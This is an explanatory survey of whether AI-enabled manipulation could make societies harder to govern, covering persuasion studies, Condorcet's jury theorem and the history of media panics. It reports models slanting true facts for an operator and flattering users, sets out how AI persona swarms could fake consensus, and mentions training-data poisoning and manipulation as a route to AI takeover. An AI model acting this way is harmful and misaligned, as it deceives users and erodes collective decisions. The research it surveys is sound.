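# Could AI-enabled manipulation make societies harder to govern? The arguments and the evidence

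## What makes a society hard to govern, and how persuasion bears on it

AI-enabled manipulation is the use of artificial intelligence, chiefly chatbots and programs that generate text, speech and images, to influence people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgment. Since chatbots came into wide use in late 2022, some researchers have argued that enough manipulation could harm a whole society, not only the people who are fooled, by making it harder to agree on what is true or to get people to abide by collective decisions. Others think these researchers are repeating old fears about new media and overestimating how easily people change their minds. The two sides disagree partly about the evidence and partly about what "harder to govern" means.

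### Four abilities

Governability is a society's ability to make collective decisions, get the losing side to accept them, and carry them out. It depends on four abilities, and a society can lose one while keeping the others.

People need to agree on enough facts to be arguing about the same thing. This requires only limited agreement, since two parties can fight bitterly over a tax while accepting the same estimate of what it raises. Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, in *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, give an American example where such agreement is missing. Republicans believe that 32% of Democrats identify as LGBTQ, but the true figure is 6%. Democrats believe that 38% of Republicans earn more than $250,000 a year, but the true figure is 2%. Voters who hold these beliefs are partly arguing against a false picture of the other party.

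Even when people agree on the facts, a society still has to turn many views into one decision. *Ungovernability*, by the sociologist Claus Offe, describes party systems so polarised that they end in chronic stalemate. It also describes a less visible failure in rich democracies. Governments saw ageing populations and climate change coming, and few people seriously dispute either problem, yet governments respond late because elections are frequent and the people who will bear most of the burden are too young to vote or not yet born.

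Once a decision is made, the losers have to accept it. Political scientists call this loser's consent. *Political Parties and Loser's Consent in American Politics* describes it as the willingness of losers to "accept their loss" and stay loyal to the political system. Donald Trump refused to concede the 2020 presidential election, and on 6 January 2021 a crowd of his supporters attacked the US Capitol to stop Congress certifying Joe Biden's victory. Janssen, in *Losing the vote, losing the faith*, discusses the attack alongside the riot in Brazil two years later, after President Lula took office, and suggests that polarisation makes loser's consent harder to obtain.

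The last ability is carrying out the decision. Hurricane Katrina killed 1,800 people in August 2005 and left a million homeless. The levees were in poor repair, the evacuation plans were deficient and the emergency management was chaotic, although nobody had decided to let New Orleans flood. In extreme cases, a state cannot enforce its rules at all in parts of its territory. Offe's examples include Somalia and Colombia.

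Offe uses Hurricane Katrina to ask how much of a disaster is due to the storm and how much to the institutions it hit. Almost any crisis can be described either way. The same difficulty will arise with AI, because two countries could receive the same large volume of fakes and fare quite differently, depending on their democratic resilience, which is the ability of democratic institutions to keep working under stress and to recover from it.

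The idea's political history is also a reason for some caution. In 1975 a report to the Trilateral Commission, a private forum of politicians, business leaders and academics, warned that democracies were becoming ungovernable. In his chapter on the United States, Samuel Huntington blamed an excess of democracy, in which newly active groups demanded more than governments could deliver while trust in authority fell. Social democrats concluded from the same troubles that governments needed more resources. Offe concludes that the remedies came at least partly from the observer's politics. Governments now face a similar temptation to blame manipulation when they dislike what their citizens have come to believe.

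### Badly governed, or captured

A society can be badly governed without being hard to govern. *What Is Governance?*, by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama (2013), defines governance as a government's ability to make and enforce rules and to deliver services, whether or not the government is democratic. Fukuyama excludes democracy from the definition so that researchers can test whether it improves governance instead of assuming that it does. Governability also requires that political losers accept the government's authority, which the definition leaves out. A society with a corrupt or clumsy government is still governable if its citizens accept that government's authority.

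Capture is harder to assess. Where rulers control most of what people hear, they may face very little open disagreement, and anyone who counted only protests and stalemates would rate that society highly. Fukuyama makes a related point about indices that reward the absence of violence. North Korea probably has little street crime and few attempted coups, but this doesn't prove that its policing is good.

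*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists two possible outcomes of AI separately: disinformation that fractures shared reality until collective decisions become impossible, and surveillance that allows authoritarian control over hundreds of millions of people. Persuasion could contribute to both. Citizens might have too little common ground if many rival persuaders influence them, or too little disagreement if one persuader dominates. A finding that chatbots draw people towards one view is therefore evidence against fragmentation, but it doesn't reduce the concern about authoritarian control.

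### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing people's beliefs, attitudes or actions through communication, including by offering reasons they can inspect. Manipulation works by deceiving people or bypassing their judgment. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) treat manipulation as one kind of persuasion, and deception, which means deliberately causing a false belief, as one kind of manipulation. They contrast manipulation with rational persuasion, in which the persuader is open about the goal and supplies facts and sound reasons, and the listener is persuaded only if the case survives scrutiny. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) instead treats persuasion and manipulation as overlapping categories, with manipulation usually marked by concealment and the exploitation of weak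 spots in judgment.

Manipulation does not require lying. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* includes nagging, guilt trips and emotional blackmail among its tactics, all of which can work on someone who has every fact right. Whether manipulation requires secrecy is disputed. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) defines manipulation as covert but notes that the philosopher Michael Klenk has offered counterexamples. It also concedes that the line between manipulation and rational persuasion is hard to draw in practice because real conversations mix the two.

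Suppose a chatbot answers questions about a proposed tax using only true statements, all taken from the case in favour. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) uses the word "paltering" for technically true statements that mislead by intentionally leaving out context. Whether the chatbot is manipulating anyone depends on how it presents itself and what its operator intends, which its answers alone do not show. If it says it speaks for the Yes campaign, it is an advocate, and readers can discount what it tells them as they would a campaign leaflet. If it poses as a neutral adviser, the same statements mislead people about what sort of evidence they are getting, which is manipulation. If its operator also wants them to conclude that no serious objection exists, it is deception.

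Current models slant true material, more by how they arrange facts than by leaving them out. *JANUS* (Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou, 2026) tested 12 configurations of language models, the programs behind chatbots, on 160 scenarios in which someone faces a decision, such as whether to buy a financial product. Each scenario came with six facts, three favourable and three adverse. Each model summarised the facts once under a neutral instruction and once in a role such as an institution's adviser, with a note that the institution wanted more people to sign up but no guidance on how to achieve that.

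The models nearly always included the adverse facts. Even the model with the most slanted selection of facts favoured the institution by only about one fact in every eleven scenarios. The models changed order and wording much more, moving favourable facts towards the front and using language kinder to the institution. For example, a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900". For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, about a fifth of the mentions of facts shifted, on balance, towards wording that served the institution's goal. For DeepSeek v4 in its reasoning mode, the figure was nearly a third. A fact-checker who checked each sentence would find few errors. Giannouris and colleagues scored the texts but did not measure their effect on readers, so the results show that the texts were slanted, but not whether the slant changes anyone's mind.

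Experiments on readers have the opposite gap, because they can show that beliefs changed but usually not whether sound argument or trickery changed them. Akbulut and colleagues therefore measure both how often a model uses manipulative tactics, which they treat as a harm in itself even when the tactics fail, and how much people's beliefs and behaviour change. They call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because honest arguments may account for some of the change. More frequent use of manipulative tactics did not reliably go with larger changes in belief or behaviour. A large persuasive effect is therefore weak evidence of manipulation, and even weaker evidence that a society will make worse decisions.

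### Who raises the concern

Much of the worry concerns epistemic security, a society's ability to produce and use reliable information. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020) ran workshops on imagined crises and argued in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies* that a democracy needs reliable information to coordinate its response to something like a pandemic. Seger (2026) renews the argument in *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience*, written for the British think tank Demos, in light of highly realistic fakes and falling trust in government and news. Summerfield and colleagues, who include political scientists and employees of AI companies, give a more balanced account. They describe ways AI could damage citizens' ability to make informed choices, the running of elections and the principles behind them, and pair each with ways it could help.

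Regulators have paid more attention to manipulation than to governability. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers of the riskiest models always to assess four dangers, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists as weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The European Partnership for Democracy (2025) objected that the code mentions risks to democratic processes only under harmful manipulation, in an appendix, and in language too abstract to act on.

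The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an official scientific statement on the subject. It is the work of over 100 experts, with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without that person's full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about how to tell it from legitimate influence. Most of the discussion concerns harm to individuals and misuse by criminals and political actors. The brief discussion of society as a whole says that manipulative content "could erode public trust in information systems", but does not claim that countries will stop being able to make decisions.

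Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments, AI systems are often at least as good as non-expert humans at changing people's views. Outside the laboratory, they find documented cases of AI-driven influence but little systematic evidence that AI manipulation is widespread or works better than human manipulation. They suggest it might not work better because getting a message in front of people often costs more than writing it, people have more to lose from a wrong belief in real life, and they hear competing views. But more powerful models, growing emotional dependence on chatbots, and training methods that may reward a model for winning users over could increase the risk. Bengio and colleagues leave open whether it will rise sharply or level off. Their evidence stops at December 2025, so it leaves out a year of newer models and studies.

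### How researchers measure a change of mind

Researchers usually ask people how much they agree with a statement, expose some of them to an AI and others to something else, and then ask again. Akbulut and colleagues, for example, used a scale from 0 to 100 and had people exchange at least five rounds of messages with a chatbot. Their comparison group read information cards instead. Those cards were also one-sided, so the study measures how much more the conversation changed people's views than slanted reading did.

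In an invented example, a comparison group rates a new tax at 50 out of 100 on average, and a group that talked to a chatbot rates it at 55, so the effect is 5 points. To judge whether that is a lot, researchers often divide it by the standard deviation (SD), a measure of how widely people's answers normally vary. If the SD is 25 points, the effect is 0.2 SD. On a question where answers vary less, with an SD of 10 points, the same 5-point effect would be 0.5 SD.

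Percentage points, unlike scale points, measure the share of people who do or believe something. If the answers follow a bell curve with an SD of 25, a shift of 5 scale points raises the share of people rating the tax above 50 from 50% to about 58%, a gain of 8 percentage points. Authors sometimes mix the two units. In Bengio and colleagues' table of experiments, "percentage points" covers both changes in self-reported agreement and a rise in the rate of errors people made when an AI sabotaged their work, so ranking the rows against each other would be a mistake.

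All of this assumes that people use the chatbot. Suppose a campaign offers it to 1,000 people chosen at random. If 200 use it and move by 5 points, and the other 800 ignore it and don't change their views, the average change among all 1,000 is 1 point, or 0.04 SD. This is the intent-to-treat effect, the average effect on everyone assigned to a treatment, whether or not it reached them. It is usually the more useful number for questions about a whole country, and it can be a fifth of the laboratory figure for the same chatbot. Neither average shows how the change is distributed, since a 5-point shift could mean that everyone moved slightly or that one person in ten moved by 50 points.

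### The question as a chain

For AI-enabled manipulation to make a society harder to govern through what its people believe, four things have to hold, each depending on the one before:

1. AI changes minds. Someone who has dealt with it, knowingly or not, comes away believing, doubting or doing something different.
2. It does so across a population. The change reaches enough people, and lasts long enough, to show up outside the study or the single conversation.
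3. The changes do not cancel. Rival persuaders, other sources of information and people's own second thoughts leave a lasting shift or a wider division.
4. Collective decisions suffer. At least one of the four abilities gets weaker, which takes more than a movement in opinion, because opinion moves all the time in countries that govern themselves perfectly well.

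## The theoretical case for harm, and the objections to each step

Nobody has yet observed all four steps together, so the case for serious harm is still largely theoretical. It is stronger for some steps than for others.

### Can AI out-persuade the best humans?

Linch (2026), in *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion*, sorts human persuaders into rough tiers: the median person, the median professional doing their own job, and the very best, such as Bill Clinton talking politics in a room or Zhou Enlai in a negotiation. Linch, who writes for the research organisation Forethought, calls an AI superhuman if it is clearly better than the top tier in several ways that matter. It doesn't need to hypnotise people or take over their minds with a string of words. Linch thinks AI could become superhuman in this sense and is reasonably likely to do so soon. Linch defines persuasion broadly to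 include lies, selective use of true facts, flattery, and changing what people think other people believe, so much of it is manipulation.

Linch estimates that the AI systems of mid-2026 persuade at a level between professional and peak human in laboratory conversations, but only between the median person and the median professional in the world at large. The laboratory estimate rests mainly on *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, 2026), and the real-world estimate rests on how little visible effect AI persuasion has had. An earlier article, *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), gives this overall impression more weight than the experiments, which are few and rather contrived.

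Evolution is one reason to expect superhuman persuasion to come late. *slightly super persuasion will do*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, includes the argument that persuading others has helped humans to reproduce for a very long time, so the human mind should already be highly tuned for it. Mathematics has hardly helped in this way, so machines should overtake people at mathematics long before persuasion. The person making this argument partly doubts it, because language models already write good legal arguments. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) quotes a 2023 post in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, predicted the opposite order. He expected AI to be capable of "superhuman persuasion well before it is superhuman at general ...".

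Human history offers little evidence about how much more persuasive than the best humans anything could be. Famous politicians mostly rose to power once or twice, in one country and one set of circumstances, so it is hard to tell whether they had great talent or were the right person at the right time. Perhaps no person or machine can persuade much better than the best humans already do.

Binder (2026), in *Persuasion as Market Making*, answers this doubt with an argument about honest persuasion. The easiest way to get people to do something is to show them, truthfully, that it would benefit them. An AI could be far better than any human at finding actions that benefit both the listener and whoever runs the AI, much as a share dealer makes money by making trades easier for both buyers and sellers. Binder concludes that honest persuasion sets a lower bound on how persuasive an AI could be,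 and that for a sufficiently intelligent model this bound is probably well above human level.

If Binder is right, the first link is more credible but less likely to lead to harm, because a person who takes good advice has not been manipulated. The exception is a bargain that benefits both parties but harms someone else. For example, an AI could truthfully tell the residents of one town that they would gain from sending their waste to the next town.

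### Getting people to listen

A chatbot can write an argument for almost nothing. Simon (2026), who studies AI's effects on society at Oxford, replies in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than being persuasive, and that changing a view they already hold is harder still. Simon cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that, including the cost of reaching people, a campaign would spend $48 to $75 on each voter it persuaded with a chatbot, compared with $100 by traditional methods.

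On those figures, a campaign with $1 million would persuade 10,000 people by traditional methods and between about 13,000 and 21,000 using AI. That difference could decide a close election, but persuasion would still be far from free.

Labour market evidence also suggests that AI is not as good as professionals at persuasion. If it were, firms whose business depends on persuasion should be adopting language models as eagerly as programmers have, but Linch finds that uptake in these industries looks normal for white-collar work. Tadepalli goes further and concludes that success in studies does not translate into persuasion in the real world, because an AI that can win a debate still cannot make anyone listen to it.

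This objection is strong against AI that has to interrupt people, as an advertisement or a canvasser does, but weaker against AI that people seek out. Friends have more influence than advertisers or campaigns because people trust them and want their approval, but winning that trust can take a person months of work and may fail. A chatbot companion, which people choose to talk to, can do that work with millions of users at very little extra cost. Its owner could later start steering those users, or sell the company to somebody who would. Nobody knows how well this would work, partly because a realistic experiment would be unethical.

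### Manufactured agreement

Another way to get attention is to join a community and stay there. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes groups of AI agents that could do this without other members noticing. It defines a swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue a shared objective while varying what they write. The agents adapt to people's responses, need little human supervision and can work across several platforms.

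A swarm would have to improve on the Internet Research Agency, a Russian organisation that ran fake accounts during the 2016 American election. Schroeder and colleagues note that 1% of Twitter users saw 70% of the agency's content, and that researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Relying on human staff limited how many posts the agency could produce and how many variations it could try. Older automated accounts were cheaper than staff but copied and pasted the same text, so platforms could catch them by looking for accounts that behaved too much alike.

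A swarm would first map a social network and find communities open to its message. It would then place personas in each one, with suitable slang, believable photographs and irregular posting times. The personas would reword the same claim for each group, drop the versions that people ignored, and like one another's posts. A user would see the claim from people who seemed to have nothing in common, perhaps including political opponents. Schroeder and colleagues call the result synthetic consensus, a false appearance of wide agreement. They argue that what their peers seem to think sways people more than evidence does. Some users would then repeat the claim themselves, which would make part of the agreement real.

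A fake crowd can mislead a careful person because it can be sensible to trust a real one. Suppose a resident thinks a local bridge is as likely to be safe as unsafe, and knows that each neighbour judges such things correctly 60% of the time. One neighbour's warning should raise the resident's estimate of the danger from 50% to 60%. If ten neighbours independently reach the same conclusion, the estimate should rise to about 98%. But if one operator runs all ten accounts and would have posted the warnings whether or not the bridge was safe, the estimate should stay at 50%. A resident who mistakes the accounts for ten independent neighbours will still arrive at 98%, by sound reasoning from a false belief.

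*When consensus becomes cheap*, an essay on the same danger, distinguishes fake crowds from ordinary misinformation, such as a fake photograph, because they change what people believe about one another rather than about an event. People use those beliefs to decide whether an opinion is respectable and whether a protest is worth joining. A swarm could therefore change how people act in public without changing their private opinions.

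Schroeder and colleagues argue that these harms would depend on platforms that reward engagement and do little to check who is speaking. Users might retreat to smaller groups or rely more on established news outlets, and platforms would have a commercial reason to act if swarms drove people away. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which examines Mali and Ethiopia, describes swarms as a plausible near-future development whose full capabilities are still emerging.

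Synthetic consensus should also get less convincing as people learn that crowds are easy to fake. But then people can also dismiss a real protest or a real surge of complaints, a version of the liar's dividend. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that some operators might even welcome exposure because it spreads confusion. A swarm could also do damage by harassing officials, journalists or researchers until they withdrew from public life. Neither harm requires the swarm to convince anyone of its message, so evidence that people are hard to persuade is less reassuring here than it is for chatbots.

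### Do rival persuaders cancel out?

Even if AI does shift opinion across a whole population, rival parties in a competitive democracy can buy the same tools. Parties have long copied one another's campaign innovations, and an advantage at one election is often gone by the next. If two equally persuasive chatbots push equally hard in opposite directions, average opinion doesn't change.

An unchanged average can hide a growing division, however. Suppose two camps of equal size rate a policy at 40 and 60 out of 100. If each side's chatbots talk mainly to its own supporters and push them 5 points further from the middle, the average stays at 50 but the gap grows from 20 points to 30. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) argues that this could happen without any campaign. Developers train chatbots partly on what users like, which encourages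 the chatbots to agree with users, and a chatbot with a long memory can tailor its agreement more closely over the years.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues set several conditions for this to become a problem for society. AI assistants would have to replace or supplement sources that used to expose people to disagreement, most people would have to use assistants that remember them, and companies would have to gain more from keeping users happy than from correcting them. They also acknowledge that earlier fears about filter bubbles, in which algorithms show people only what they agree with, were overstated.

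Competition might also favour the less scrupulous side. According to Schroeder and colleagues, well-meaning groups couldn't answer malicious swarms with swarms of their own, partly because social media rewards outrage, fear and group loyalty, and partly because an honest group cannot impersonate or deceive people without giving up its honesty. This is plausible for social media feeds but less so for conversations with chatbots. Simon reports that packing in more facts made models more persuasive, and honest groups can do that too.

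The case is harder to answer when the rivals share a slant. A handful of companies make the models that most people use, and they train them on similar text by similar methods. In the Google paper *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn of "monocultures" in which everyone gathers information, frames problems and weighs evidence in the same way. If the government, the opposition and the newspapers all draft their arguments with models that overlook the same option, competing with each other won't lead them to consider it.

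Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues do not expect AI to convert everyone to one ideology. They draw on older research which found that the media had modest power to change opinions directly, but more influence over which subjects people thought about and how they described them. They also argue that a chatbot's slant is harder to correct than a newspaper's. A rival paper can read a misleading front page and attack it, but millions of private conversations leave nothing comparable to attack. Competition may push companies to build models with more original ideas for scientific research, but there is less demand for originality in government communications, legal work or everyday questions.

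An outsider could even supply the slant. Schroeder and colleagues describe a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that duplicates articles across hundreds of clumsily designed websites that few people read. The articles are probably meant to be picked up by the software that collects training text for language models. If the technique works, it would introduce the same falsehood into rival products at once, without any of the companies intending it.

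These arguments imply that shared models should make people's reasoning more alike, but that flattering assistants should harden their disagreements. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues consider the two effects compatible, since people could come to hold more distant opinions while describing them in the same few ways. They may be right, but a theory that allows for both convergence and division is hard to refute until someone specifies where to expect each.

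### Do changed beliefs lead to worse decisions?

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier is probably the best-known critic of the idea that people are easy to fool. In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), Mercier argues that humans evolved epistemic vigilance, a set of habits for deciding whom and what to believe. People compare a new claim with what they already know. They are more willing to accept a surprising claim if it comes with a good argument, and they consider whether the speaker is competent and has a reason to mislead them. Without such defences, listeners would have lost so much to liars that they would have stopped listening, and communication would not have become so useful.

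Falsehoods do spread, but Mercier argues that they spread mostly among people who already favour them, often because they justify something those people wanted to think or do anyway. Many of these beliefs also have little effect on behaviour. In 2016 a conspiracy theory spread that a pizzeria in Washington was holding children captive. One man turned up with a rifle, but most believers did nothing like that, and some left the restaurant a one-star review. On this view, people already have all the congenial falsehoods they want, so a machine that produces a million more will attract few new believers.

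This is a serious objection to any forecast that assumes more fakes will lead to proportionately more false beliefs. It also suggests that people err more often by rejecting good information than by accepting bad information. If so, a more persuasive source of accurate information could improve public decisions.

But vigilance depends on clues, and AI can make some of them unreliable. A long, well-organised letter used to show that somebody cared enough to write it, and several people saying the same thing used to suggest that several people had reached the same conclusion. Checking claims against known facts also gives little protection against the slanted arrangement of true claims that Giannouris and colleagues found. People may learn to look for better clues, as they learned to distrust emails offering an inheritance, but that takes time and they will make mistakes while they learn.

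A falsehood can also damage a society without changing anyone's mind. A voter who has long suspected that the other party cheats will find false reports of ballot stuffing plausible, and those reports may turn a private suspicion into a refusal to accept the result. Schroeder and colleagues describe an extreme version in which swarms spread doubts about electoral commissions, courts and statistics offices until the public tolerates "emergency" measures such as postponing an election. This risk remains even if, as Mercier observes, people seek out what they already believe, because loser's consent can fail among a minority who needed no persuading.

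Decisions can deteriorate even if nobody's beliefs change, for example when machine-written submissions overwhelm the agency that has to read them.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

In 1785 the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published a theorem that can be used to calculate exactly how much a change in beliefs would matter to a majority vote in an idealised case. In this case, a group chooses between two options, one of which is correct. The members decide independently, and each has the same better-than-even chance of choosing correctly. The majority is then more likely to be right than any one member, and the probability that it is right approaches certainty as the group grows.

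If 1,001 voters are each right 55% of the time, about 551 will vote correctly on average, and chance typically moves that total by about 16 in either direction. The majority is wrong only if the total falls to 500 or below. That would be a drop of about 51, more than three times the typical variation, so the majority is right about 99.9% of the time.

Now suppose that a persuader makes every voter slightly less likely to be right. The table also gives the results for a larger electorate.

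| Each voter's chance of being right | Majority of 1,001 is right | Majority of 100,001 is right |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 54% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 52% | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 51% | 74% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 49% | 26% | under 0.1% |

If every voter's chance of being right drops by one point, the majority is barely affected, but a drop of six points turns a nearly infallible majority into one that is usually wrong. In the larger electorate, the majority is almost always right until the average voter's chance of being right falls to 50%, and below that it is almost always wrong. Adding voters cancels out their individual mistakes, so a mistake that they all share is more likely to decide the result.

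Reach matters as much as persuasive power in this calculation. If a persuader lowers its listeners' accuracy by six percentage points but only a fifth of voters listen, average accuracy falls by 1.2 points and the majority of 1,001 voters is still right about 99% of the time. Someone who expects AI's effects to be small or patchy can therefore accept the theorem without being worried. The effects matter most where voters are close to evenly divided or where many of them use the same source.

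Influence can also work by getting some people to copy a single source. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) discusses a standard model in which each voter follows an "opinion leader" with a certain probability and otherwise uses independent judgement. Suppose independent voters are right 55% of the time and the leader is wrong. If 5% of voters follow the leader, the chance that a given voter is right falls to about 52%, and the majority of 1,001 voters is right 92% of the time. If more than one voter in eleven follows, or about 9%, a given voter is more likely to be wrong than right. Karge gives a general formula for this limit. If independent voters are more likely to choose the right option than any other by a margin *d*, the share who follow must stay below *d*/(1 + *d*) to guarantee that a large enough electorate gets the right answer, however bad the leader is. In this example, the margin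 is 10 points (55% minus 45%), so the limit is 0.10/1.10, or about 9%.

Such influence could be hard to notice. Karge shows that when the leader is exactly as competent as the voters, the correlation between any two votes is the square of the probability of following. If 20% of voters follow, the correlation is only 0.04, so comparing any two voters would show almost no connection. But the majority of 1,001 is now right only 55% of the time, no more often than a single voter, because it nearly always agrees with the leader.

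Real electorates differ from this model in ways that help both sides of the argument:

- The theorem assumes that one option is objectively correct, which Dietrich and Spiekermann identify as its main metaphysical assumption. That may suit the question of whether a dam will hold. A vote on whether to tax land or wages is largely about interests and values, and there may be no correct answer for manipulation to hide.
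- Real voters were never independent. They share newspapers, parties and friends, so the figure of 99.9% does not describe any real electorate before AI. Majorities can still find the truth if the connections are loose enough. *Majority Correctness in Social Networks* (2026) describes work showing that this is possible when people mainly influence their neighbours, or when influence is spread widely enough. A few AI models that advise a whole country would be a much more concentrated influence.
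- Independence and competence pull against each other, as Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue. Reading the same good evidence makes voters better informed, but it also makes them more alike. An accurate AI would do the same. If voters started at 49%, a common push of six points towards the truth would raise the majority's success rate from 26% to 99.9%.

The theorem also covers only the vote, not whether the losers accept the result or whether officials can carry it out. A society could therefore choose correctly every time and still be hard to govern.

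### When rulers do the manipulating

A government could use the same methods as campaigns, companies and foreign states on its own citizens, and that might make them easier to govern, at least for a time. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* warns that the danger exists both in weak states and where political actors are well able to organise digital influence. Schroeder and colleagues add that domestic political elites are often among the most prolific sources of misleading information, which gives them little reason to restrict the tools.

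China ran a large operation of this kind before generative AI. In *How the Chinese Government Fabricates Social Media Posts for Strategic Distraction, Not Engaged Argument* (2017), the political scientists Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Margaret Roberts analysed leaked emails from a district propaganda office. They used the posts in the emails to identify similar ones elsewhere, and estimated that the government fabricated about 448 million social media posts a year. The posts rarely argued with critics or even mentioned controversial subjects. Most praised the country, its revolutionary history or the Communist Party, and they came in bursts, often when a protest seemed possible.

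This is manipulation, because government employees were posing as ordinary citizens, but its aim was to change the subject. An experiment that measured whether the posts changed anyone's opinion of the government could find no effect even if the operation was working as intended. The operation also took a lot of human labour, which language models could now replace.

A government that succeeds at this will face little open opposition, but that can hide private discontent. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), the economist Timur Kuran describes how people misrepresent what they want because of social pressure, which he calls preference falsification. Citizens who dislike a government may praise it in public, and each then sees a crowd of apparent supporters and concludes that speaking up would be dangerous.

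Public opinion can then change very suddenly. Imagine ten people who would all like to protest but differ in how many others must be protesting before they join. One will protest alone. Two need two others, and the next six need three others, four others, and so on up to eight. The tenth will never protest. At first, only one person protests. But if one of the two who need two others becomes slightly bolder and needs only one, there are two protesters. That brings out a third, then a fourth, and so on until nine are protesting, though hardly anyone's private opinion has changed. Kuran used this mechanism to explain why the fall of the communist governments of eastern Europe in 1989 surprised nearly everyone, including the governments' opponents.

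AI could either hide discontent or reveal it to the government. Fake supporters would make each dissatisfied citizen feel more alone, and so delay protest. They would also hide the public's real wishes from officials, who could go on making unpopular decisions until protests broke out. But an AI that millions of people confide in could let a government detect discontent it couldn't see before, in time to make concessions or arrests. Kuran's theory explains why calm under manipulation may be fragile, but it gives no way to predict how long the calm would last when the ruler has better information than the citizens.

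### From poor coordination to catastrophe

A common argument is that a society that cannot agree on facts or act together will handle every other emergency worse. A government may need people to accept a vaccine, leave a city or ration fuel within days, and it will struggle if many of them think the emergency is invented. Few people expect manipulation alone to destroy a civilisation.

If manipulation weakens coordination, it could make catastrophe more likely even if emergencies become no more frequent. Suppose a potentially catastrophic emergency arises in 2% of years and society fails to contain it one time in ten. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 50 years is then about 10%. If weaker coordination raises the failure rate to one in five, that chance rises to about 18%. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured how much manipulation would change the failure rate. The change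 might be smaller than we would expect from peacetime, because people in immediate danger have a stronger reason to find out what is true.

AI itself could be one of the emergencies. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues argue that if AI weakens public consensus and the enforcement of rules, society will be less able to respond to more dangerous AI later. Linch similarly argues that false beliefs could lead people to make worse choices as systems more intelligent than humans arrive. Linch also considers superhuman manipulation a key ability in many of the earliest and most probable ways an AI could take control from humans. But in a note added after evidence that AI research was speeding up, Linch judged superhuman persuasion somewhat less likely to come before fully automated AI research.

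Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, require such arguments to give separate evidence for each step from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe, including an account of why people could not intervene or recover. A bitterly divided country that mishandles a pandemic suffers a disaster, but it may govern itself well again twenty years later.

The argument also becomes less likely to hold with each uncertain step. If each of the four links from persuasion to worse decisions had a 70% chance of holding, given the ones before it, the whole chain would have a 24% chance, before considering whether worse decisions led to catastrophe. That figure would understate the total risk if harassment, general distrust or overloaded agencies could do similar damage without the earlier links.

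Sienicki and Sienicki also describe a permanent loss in which people gradually give up their influence over the future and the means of getting it back, without any need for a sudden disaster. Linch worries that persuasion could entrench preferences people would not have reached through better reflection, which would be a loss of this kind. Kuran's hidden dissenters offer some protection against ordinary propaganda, because they still know what they want and may act on it when they discover how many others agree. AI would remove that protection if it could change what people privately want.

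## What happened with print, radio, television and social media

Warnings that a new medium will ruin the public's judgment are far older than AI. Protzko and Schooler, in *What I Didn't Grow Up With Is Dangerous*, go back to Socrates, who complained that writing would make learners forgetful. Many people find this history reassuring, and their argument from precedent has three steps:

1. Whenever a new medium spread, observers expected it to make the public gullible or uncontrollable.
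2. Each time, societies adapted and went on governing themselves.
3. AI is another new medium, so societies will probably adapt to it too.

*Avoiding Irrelevance*, a critique of psychological research on technology, makes a strong version of the second claim. It argues that once most people use a technology, early concerns prove "overinflated and then inaccurate". Jungherr (2023) is more careful in *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*, and expects AI to help some political actors more than others, as the printing press, newspapers and broadcasting did. But most people follow the news only loosely and rely on shortcuts and social ties when they vote, so a medium that changes the news affects only part of what decides an election.

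### A long record of alarm

After the First World War, many writers believed propaganda was enormously powerful. The political scientist Harold Lasswell called it the "new hammer and anvil of social solidarity" in 1927. Later scholars used the term "hypodermic needle" for the idea that a message injects a belief straight into its audience, although probably few researchers ever held so simple a view.

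Paul Lazarsfeld, Bernard Berelson and Hazel Gaudet did much to discredit it in *The People's Choice* (1944). During the 1940 presidential campaign they interviewed about 600 people in Erie County, Ohio, repeatedly between May and November. By October, 53% still held the intention they had started with, and only 8% had switched from one party to the other. People mostly read and listened to their own side. When something did influence them, it was often a conversation with an acquaintance who followed politics closely. Lazarsfeld and colleagues called such acquaintances "opinion leaders" and concluded that the media reached many voters second-hand, through them.

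This was good evidence against the idea that propaganda is all-powerful, but both parties in the contest had newspapers, money and airtime, so their efforts may largely have cancelled out. The study couldn't show what a broadcaster with no opponent would achieve.

In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the children she studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Orben (2020) uses this example in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics* to introduce a four-stage cycle. The public becomes worried about a technology, politicians ask scientists for answers, the scientists start from scratch because no theory carries over from the last technology, and a newer technology arrives before they finish.

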